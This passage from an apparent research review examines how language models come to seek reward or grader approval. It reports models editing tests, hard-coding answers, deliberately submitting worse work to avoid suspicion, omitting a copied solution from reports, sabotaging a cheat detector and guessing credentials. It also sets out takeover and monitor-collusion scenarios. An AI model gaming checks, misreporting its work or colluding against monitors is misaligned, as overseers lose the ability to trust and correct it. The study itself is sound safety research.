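No one knows for certain what o3 is aiming at, so testing the method on o3 can't show whether it works. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known preferences. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favored the authority that the model had learned to please. In the version trained to please the grader, the gap favored the grader over users by 81 points.

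The version trained to please users did worse, leaning slightly toward the grader on average across the three other tests. The researchers point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and that this version had learned its role least reliably. It had still moved toward users compared with the original. The size of a gap is less trustworthy than a change in it, because the documents about one authority may be more believable than those about another. This doesn't undermine the finding about o3, which concerns a change between checkpoints given the same documents.

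Redwood Research supplied a more independent check. It had trained two models on programming tasks with editable tests, and both had learned to cheat by changing the tests. After this training, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 in the gpt-oss-120b model and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the first model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The documents never mentioned the cheats that these models had learned, so a narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why they became more responsive to a grader's preference for how to build lists.

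The grader-gap experiments separate the grader's verdict from the wishes of users and developers, and they find that the verdict had a growing influence on o3. They do not separate the verdict from the computed number. The documents describe a grader that gives higher scores to a certain style, and a model that wants the grader's approval has as much reason to adopt that style as one that wants a large reward in memory.

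Højmark and colleagues also say that their definition doesn't distinguish terminal from instrumental pursuit. Like Carlsmith's engineer, a model may want approval for its own sake or for what it brings, such as protection from being retrained. Both kinds of model behave the same way while someone is grading. The experiment may not fully rule out a well-meaning model that has come to equate what people want with what earns reward, since such a model might trust the grader's preferences over any stated policy.

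### Traces of the grader inside Claude

A model can think about its grader without saying so. In separate tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Anthropic has looked for unstated thoughts about graders in its models' internal activity.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model in May, says that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded and that this has modest effects on its behavior. Højmark and colleagues, citing the same document, report that a monitor that read the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

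Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, contains a much fuller study. The study mainly used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Researchers translated the activity at 50 random points in what the model wrote during a training episode, then had another Claude model judge the translations. The researchers distinguished "nominal" awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, in which it considers how its actions will look to the grader.

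Most of the awareness was nominal. Exploitative awareness appeared almost entirely in programming environments that Anthropic had classed as having a high risk of models exploiting an AI grader. Both kinds increased in those environments during training, though nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also recorded an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes. The translations can be wrong, but when Anthropic compared them with a simpler measure, based on the difference in activity between prompts that mention grading and prompts that don't, the two broadly agreed.

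Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affected behavior by suppressing the internal pattern associated with grading while the model worked. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward for behavior also fell, and fell furthest when Anthropic suppressed the pattern most specifically related to exploiting a judge. The model's solutions to the programming problems stayed largely the same.

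In transcripts from real use inside Anthropic, the model showed little awareness of a grader. When researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became rarer but awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts must also have been encouraging the habits. The version Anthropic studied differs from the released model in important ways, and Anthropic doesn't consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment.

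These measurements show that the model's beliefs about its grader influence what it does in training, which we wouldn't expect from a reflex without any concept of a grader. But Anthropic didn't test cases in which the grader and someone else wanted different things. A user might be indifferent to a sentence advertising good conduct, or even like it. We can therefore infer little from the results about whom the model would favor in a conflict. They also don't show whether the model aims at the grader's approval or at the reward itself, because the grader's judgment determines the reward.

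Individual cases show sharper conflicts. In one, Mythos 5 found the finished solution to a programming task in the project's history, where nothing forbade it to look. In its written reasoning, it justified copying a detail as a sensible naming choice, but the translation of its internal activity described reasoning that had to look like good practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". Its final report to the user didn't mention the solution.

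Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, faced a rare conflict between matching the labels and avoiding suspicion from people who might check its work. According to Højmark and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's account, the model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that cared only about matching the labels would have submitted the perfect solution. Like Cotra's Alex, however, this model could still have been aiming at the final recorded number, if it expected an inspector to cancel a score obtained by cheating.

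Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model mentions grading more often in agentic programming environments than in environments meant to train alignment. On matched programming tasks, the rate was similar to Claude Opus 5's. Some training environments for computer use had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and it later did similar things in environments outside its training. Either a habit that spread or a general interest in getting a passing grade could explain this behavior.

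### Biases known only from reading

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether a model deliberately trained to please reward models would act on new facts about those reward models. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five.

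The model also exploited those five, although it had only read about them. A habit of putting chocolate in recipes wouldn't lead a model to exploit an unrelated bias, so it had to connect what it had read about reward models with a general tendency to give them what they like. The behavior therefore distinguishes flexibly pursuing a favorable verdict from repeating memorized tricks. It also distinguishes pursuing the reward model's verdict from doing what the user wants, since someone who asks for a soup recipe presumably doesn't want chocolate in it.

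The researchers installed this aim on purpose, so the experiment shows only that a language model can have it and apply it to new cases. Studies like the one on o3 are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces it. The experiment also doesn't separate the verdict from the number, because a biased reward model gives a high score to whatever its biases favor.

### Tests that contradict the task

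The task itself can contain the conflict, without invented documents or special training. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two collections of programming problems so that no correct program could pass. LiveCodeBench consists of short algorithm problems, and SWE-bench consists of faults to fix in real software spread over many files. The instructions told models to give the written description priority and not to change the tests. A model could therefore pass only by cheating, so the share of problems it passed was its cheating rate.

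The tests were altered in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one, much as the faulty answer key replaces 408 with 418. A "conflicting" change keeps the right answer and adds a second test that requires a different answer to the same question.

The second kind makes for a cleaner experiment. A model given a single test that requires 418 might infer that the test reflects what the user wants and that the description is out of date. It could then pass the test in good faith, even if that went against its instructions. Conflicting tests rule out this explanation, because nobody can want a multiplication function that returns both 408 and 418 for the same inputs.

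Some models passed anyway. They wrote functions that counted their own calls and gave a different answer the second time, or returned an object that compared equal to anything. They also wrote code that recognized the test and treated it as a special case, or edited the tests. On the conflicting version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 and o3 used each of these four methods in more than 14% of their cheats, whereas Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in at least 79% of theirs.

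GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%. Zhong and colleagues measured these rates after working on the instructions to make cheating as rare as they could.

| Change in the conflicting tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate |
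|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench: from loose instructions to strict ones | 92% to 1% |
| SWE-bench: from loose instructions to strict ones | 66% to 54% |
| SWE-bench: adding a way to stop and flag the problem | 54% to 9% |

The strict instructions told the model not to shape its code around the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. They had a huge effect on GPT-5 on short problems and a smaller one on o3, whose rate fell from above 85% to 33%. A model determined to pass regardless of instructions wouldn't respond so strongly to their wording. But a model that cares about its grader might read the new wording as a description of what the grader now rewards, so this result doesn't show whose approval the model wants.

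The results of letting models flag a problem are similarly ambiguous. A model could submit a short message asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once without a pass. GPT-5 and o3 used this option often enough to bring their cheating rates down to 9% and 12%, although Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. This counts against the idea that the two OpenAI models would do anything to pass a test. Many of their cheats seem to have come from being sent back to try again after each failure, with no acceptable way to stop. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised cheating from 33% to 38%. Still, a model that suspected its honesty was being tested would also have flagged the problem.

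ImpossibleBench separates passing the visible tests from doing what the user wrote. It doesn't show whether a model that passes is aiming at the verdict or the number, or has only learned to keep trying until the tests pass. METR's observation that models cheated even when no reward was at stake applies here too.

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also reduced honest performance. Hiding tests can be less reliable with more recent models. Højmark and colleagues report that during METR's evaluation in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Other new models cheat less. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in cheating in its training environments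 at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

### A model that grades itself

None of these studies separates the grader's verdict from the numerical score, because the verdict determines the score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* comes closer to isolating the score by giving the model direct control of it. It tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news story in one sentence.

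Each model trained under three conditions. In the control condition, the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the training code ignored the grade and used the outside measure. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward. Training ran for 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples of a task.

When Llama summarized news under the third condition, its reward soon rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, reward and quality were both about 0.20. The experimenters calculated

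grade inflation = average self-grade − average accuracy

and found an inflation of about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews when the grade was the reward. They suggest that the temptation is greater on ambiguous tasks, where a model has less hope of earning a high grade honestly. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn to inflate its grades without abandoning the task.

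When the grade carried no reward, inflation was near zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, but still about 0.55 for summaries. Control of the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation for summaries. The experimenters attribute the remaining 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence, but part of it may come from the scale. They measured summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference version, so a good summary that uses different words scores low. A model that honestly gave such a summary 0.7 would appear to be inflating its grade.

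The experiment shows clearly what training rewards, but it is much weaker evidence of what the models were aiming at. The prompts were identical whether or not the grade counted, so nothing in the input indicated that the grade was the reward. The models wrote high grades more often because training had reinforced high grades. Summary quality dropped because the reward no longer depended on the summary, so training did not favor good ones.

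The design also doesn't separate the verdict from the number. The model acts as the grader, and its verdict is the reward, so a model seeking a favorable verdict and one seeking a high number would both write a 1. Both aims conflict with the quality of the work, but not with each other. To separate the verdict from the number, an experiment would need an outside judge who could see that the work was bad while the model changed the score.

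The experimenters caution that removing the reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model might inflate its grades because people will read them when deciding whether to release it. It would then be aiming at the readers' opinion, but its grades might look just like those of a model that inflates them out of old habit.

### Editing the reward

Researchers have tried giving models direct access to their reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a Claude model on a series of tasks it could exploit, with each exploit slightly more serious than the last. The first task rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views. A later one let it edit a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The final test, which was not part of the training, gave it access to the code that calculated its reward.

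The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without the earlier training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. The lower count that Turner cites is close to the number of concealed edits, and by either count the model tampered in far fewer than 1% of trials. When the researchers retrained the model not to exploit the early tasks, it tampered less often but didn't stop.

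This test comes closer than the others to separating the reward from a person's verdict, because the model could raise its reward without persuading anyone that its work was good. But a few dozen edits aren't enough to establish what the model wanted. It had already learned to alter a checklist that determined its score, and it may have altered another file because that file appeared to serve the same purpose. A slightly broader version of the old habit would explain this without any interest in reward as such.

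The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, since later models have had much more reinforcement learning and find cheats without a prepared series of lessons. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) used programming environments from Anthropic's real training. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. But the cheats made programs appear to pass their tests, so the study doesn't show whether the models were aiming for a passing verdict or the reward that came with it.

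Mallen has proposed a more direct test, in which developers isolate a model, truthfully tell it that it can control its own reward there, and watch what it does. If the model set its reward to the maximum, knowing that everyone could see it had done no work, it would be hard to explain that choice as approval-seeking. If it declined, it might not care about its reward, or it might not believe the offer, which it would have some reason to doubt after so many experiments with deceptive setups.

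## How each aim plays out once training ends

Once developers release a model, most of the questions it answers have no recorded label, and often nothing grades its answers or computes a loss. A user who asks for 17 × 24 just wants the product. A model that had learned to aim at low loss might then have no loss to lower.

### Acting as if in training

A model in this position could keep acting as though it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. Redwood Research describes such a model as "conditioning" on being in training. The model works out the most likely way its situation could be a training episode, then does whatever would score best there. A model could instead weight its loss-seeking by the probability it assigns to being in training. Its other motives would then have more influence when that probability was very low.

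Suppose a coding model can cheat on a task, which would raise its reward by 0.5 in training. Its motivation to be helpful favors honest work by 0.1 on the same scale. If it always assumes that it is in training, it cheats every time. If it instead multiplies the 0.5 gain by p, the probability it assigns to being in training, it cheats only when 0.5 × p exceeds 0.1, which means p is above 20%.

Training seems to favor the model that always assumes it is in training, because the other model would sometimes mistake a training episode for real use, do honest work and lose reward. But Redwood Research points out that this pressure may be weak. If even the most realistic training episode leaves p at 40%, both models cheat throughout training and earn the same reward. They behave differently only after release, when p might drop to 5%. Training would favor one over the other only if some episodes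 were realistic enough to bring p below 20%. Making training more realistic may therefore also encourage models to act as if they are always in training.

A loss-seeker might also try to get its work into the training data, since only then would it receive a real score. Suppose developers tell a model that they will train on a conversation only if the model misbehaves in it. The model could misbehave to get the conversation included, but the misbehavior would then get a low reward, and training would weaken whatever had caused it. So training favors a model that ignores how likely its work is to be selected and tries to score well in case it is.

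It isn't obvious which kind of model is safer. A model that always assumes it is in training will repeat the faults that training rewarded, but it will also do good work wherever the scoring was sound. If a model instead comes to believe that training has ended, its behavior will depend largely on its other motives. Redwood Research expects that a slightly virtuous model might then do better safety research, while a slight wish for long-term power could also gain influence over what a model does. Nostalgebraist's observation that models cheat when a task looks graded and work honestly otherwise fits the second kind, though separate habits for separate settings would also explain it.

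A model might also end up unsure what to want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a model that sees its own work has transformed its surroundings and knows its developers don't train models after release. It can't easily believe that a reward is coming, so it might start to reflect on what to pursue. The result is hard to predict, but Redwood Research worries that the model would tend to adopt long-term goals, because such goals give it a reason to preserve and spread them.

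### Aims that still refer to something

A model that aims at the data-generating process avoids most of this difficulty. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, the camera is "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", which means the same thing after release even though there is no longer a training set to match. A model with this camera can keep predicting without pretending that anyone will score it. It still has to work out how the camera applies to new cases, such as a prompt that could have come from several sources or one that no person collected.

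An aim at the developers' intent may be harder to learn, but it carries over after training for a similar reason. The developers and users still exist and still want things, and a model can ask them what they want.

The grader's verdict is an intermediate case because another judge can replace the grader. OpenAI counts a monitor in deployment as a grader that a reward-seeker might try to satisfy, along with the reward model in training and the grader in a test. A model could therefore keep seeking approval after training, but from a monitor or a user. The computed number has no such natural substitute unless developers keep training the model on its deployed work, which Redwood Research thinks they may well do.

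### Why a high number might not be enough

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a capable model that wants only a high number would set the number and then go to great lengths to protect it. They start from the box-and-camera argument that an agent may come to care about its sensors' readings. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and then has a reason to eliminate anyone who might remove it. Cohen says the agent could always make its sensors a little safer by using more energy to defend them, even against comets, and that people would eventually have no energy left for growing food.

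To get the maximum reward forever, such an agent would have to change a value in memory and also stop anyone from changing it back. When a host of Hear This Idea suggested that just changing the value would be easier than taking over the world, Cohen replied that people would notice and shut the agent down.

The value of extra security depends heavily on how far ahead the agent cares about reward. Cohen imagined an agent that could raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Suppose it gets one reward a day, worth at most 1, and gets none if it fails. The higher chance then adds about 330 to its expected total reward. For an agent that cares about only the next 100 rewards, it adds 0.00009.

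Even that tiny gain would be worth taking if it were free, and nothing in the agent's aim makes energy costly. But seizing resources takes time and might fail. Suppose it takes K steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and succeeds with probability s. After that the agent earns 1 per step if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Ordinary work earns an average of r per step. In an episode of T steps, seizing control pays when

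s × (T − K) > r × T

If K is 1,000, s is 0.9 and r is 0.8, seizing control is the better option only if the episode is longer than 9,000 steps. If s is only 0.7, it is never the better option, however long the episode is. The agent needs enough time to act, but it also needs to be more confident of seizing control than of doing well by ordinary work.

Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't behave this way, and *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* discusses short-sightedness as one way to avoid the problem. Redwood Research also partly doubts that an aim confined to one episode would motivate a model to take over the world. But it argues that a capable enough model might find it safer to enforce the outcome it wants than to rely on people, who are unpredictable and would be living through a chaotic shift in power. This argument is strongest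 for a model that cares about its score over a long period, because people then have more time to change their minds.

A number-seeker with a short episode might be one of the easier dangerous models to notice. It loses nothing if its developers catch it later, so it has little reason to hide a crude attempt to alter its score. Grader exploitation can be harder to notice because the work looks good. Redwood Research considers grader exploitation the main near-term risk from models that seek high scores, especially in safety research, where people can't easily check quality. Research on making AI more capable has clearer measures of success, so the same models could speed up AI development while leaving people falsely confident that it was safe. Wireheading is therefore the most dangerous outcome only for a capable model that cares about its score over a long enough period, while fooling the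 grader could do more harm if the model cares about just one short task.

### How long the model takes its episode to be

The training setup determines which consequences affect a model's score, but the model may have a different idea of where its episode ends. Redwood Research contrasts a model that expects a reward after building one training environment with a model that treats its whole deployment as one episode. The first would hardly have time to disempower anyone before its reward arrived, while the second might have months. A commenter on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* similarly argues that training rewards cover actions over a limited time, so a model should have reason to seek power secretly only if doing so increases its reward within that time. The commenter thinks the time is currently too short, though it could grow.

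Developers can shorten episodes by dividing up the work. A company could give many copies of a model small tasks with limited budgets and score each separately, instead of asking one model to advance the frontier of AI. Redwood Research expects this to make the copies worse at working together, much as bureaucracy slows down a large organization, so companies might not do it until they have seen serious misbehavior.

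Shorter tasks help less if the model counts other copies' rewards as its own. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) suggests that a model might start out this way, because its training text usually refers to an AI by one name, as if all its copies were one individual. As weak evidence, it cites a model that had learned to cheat and then sabotaged a classifier meant to detect cheating. Nobody was going to use the classifier on that episode, so the sabotage could only have helped on other episodes. Carlsmith distinguishes models that want reward over all time from those that want it on the episode, and counts the first group as schemers if they seek good scores in order to gain power later.

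Training can discourage the broader aim when episodes affect one another. For example, developers may finish a task and then reward the model separately for honestly confessing any cheating. A model that seeks only the confession's reward will confess. One that seeks reward in future episodes may keep quiet so that developers don't fix the loophole, and so score worse on the confession. Where episodes don't interact like this, the broader aim may survive. The same post gives a tentative 55% chance that a reward-seeker in the near future would seek reward only in its current episode, a 20% chance that it would seek reward in later episodes without protecting that aim from training, and a 25% chance that it would seek later reward and protect that aim. The post also warns that a model's aim could broaden during deployment, such as through notes its copies leave one another.

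Behavior on short tasks can't easily show which aim a model has, because a model with either aim would try to score high now. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who studied o3 recalls that people often found the model's reasoning less concerning because it was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker". The researcher thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

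### Payments promised later

A model with a short episode may still have an aim that extends into the distant future if someone could add a reward to the episode's stored record years later and train on it.

Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another. The monitor normally has no reason to protect the other copy, because it wants only its own reward, and it expects a reward of 0.9 for reporting an attack. The attacking copy promises to take control of the company's computers and then reward the monitor for having stayed silent. If silence earns nothing otherwise and the highest possible reward is 1, the monitor should accept only if it thinks the attacker has more than a 90% chance of succeeding and keeping its promise. But if the monitor thinks that larger numbers are always better and the attacker offers 100, a chance of just over 0.9% is enough.

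The promise is believable because the attacker would give up almost nothing by keeping it. Cohen describes a similar offer, in which one very advanced agent tells weaker ones that it will secure maximal reward for all of them if they don't interfere. He sees no reason for them to refuse. Redwood Research adds that an offer may be unnecessary. A model could start helping the likely winner because it guesses that whoever ends up in power will reward past help. Redwood Research considers this plausible but quite uncertain, and a model that doesn't care what happens years from now would ignore the possible reward.

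Redwood Research compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer only as long as obeying looks like the best way to get food. Developers could try to remain the model's best source of reward by reliably giving it most of the reward it seeks while it cooperates. They could also delete monitors' transcripts so that nobody could train on them later. Another proposal is to train copies of a model in situations that look identical but use reward functions from different people, then deploy only the copy that learned from the developers' own. This is meant to teach models to respond only to the developers' incentives.

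How much such rewards can influence a model depends on its aim. A later owner of the records can write any number into them, but can't change what a rater thought at the time. A model that aims for that rater's good opinion therefore gains nothing from the reward, and neither does one that aims to do what its developers meant.

### Four aims in four situations

| What the model aims at | A wrong label | A grader the model can fool | A score the model can alter | No score at all |
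|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computed number | Grader exploitation: copies errors it can foresee | Grader exploitation: fools the grader | Wireheading: alters the score | Depends on whether it acts as if in training |
| The labels or the grader's verdict | Grader exploitation: copies errors it can foresee | Grader exploitation: fools the grader | Depends on whether it wants the recorded verdict or the grader's opinion | Depends on whom it treats as the judge |
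| The process behind the data | Depends on where the error arose | Benign: has no use for the grader's approval | Benign: leaves the score alone | Benign if it ignores its own influence |
| What the developers meant | Benign: gives the right answer | Benign: does the task | Benign: leaves the score alone | Benign: does the task |

The number-seeker's behavior varies most when there is no score. If it acts as if it were still in training, it will answer 408 to a plain question and still hard-code answers when it sees a test file. If it weighs the evidence that training is over, its other motives determine what it does. A capable model that plans far ahead might instead try to get someone to start scoring it again, or take over the equipment and score itself, which would be wireheading.

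A model that aims at the verdict might seek either recorded approval or the rater's good opinion. Altering the score would be wireheading in the first case but pointless in the second. After training, the model might try to please a user or a monitor instead. This is benign if the new judge can tell good work from bad, and grader exploitation otherwise.

A model that aims at the process will repeat the publisher's 418 but ignore an error that someone introduced into the labels later. Repeating 418 isn't an attempt to exploit a grader, but if a user puts the figure on an invoice, the invoice will still be wrong. Even when nothing scores the model, it could imitate a hostile author, or choose self-fulfilling predictions if it takes its own influence into account.

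Everything in the bottom row depends on the model being right about what its developers meant. A model that believes those developers want whatever scores well will behave more like one that aims at the verdict, though no further rewards reinforce that belief once training has stopped.
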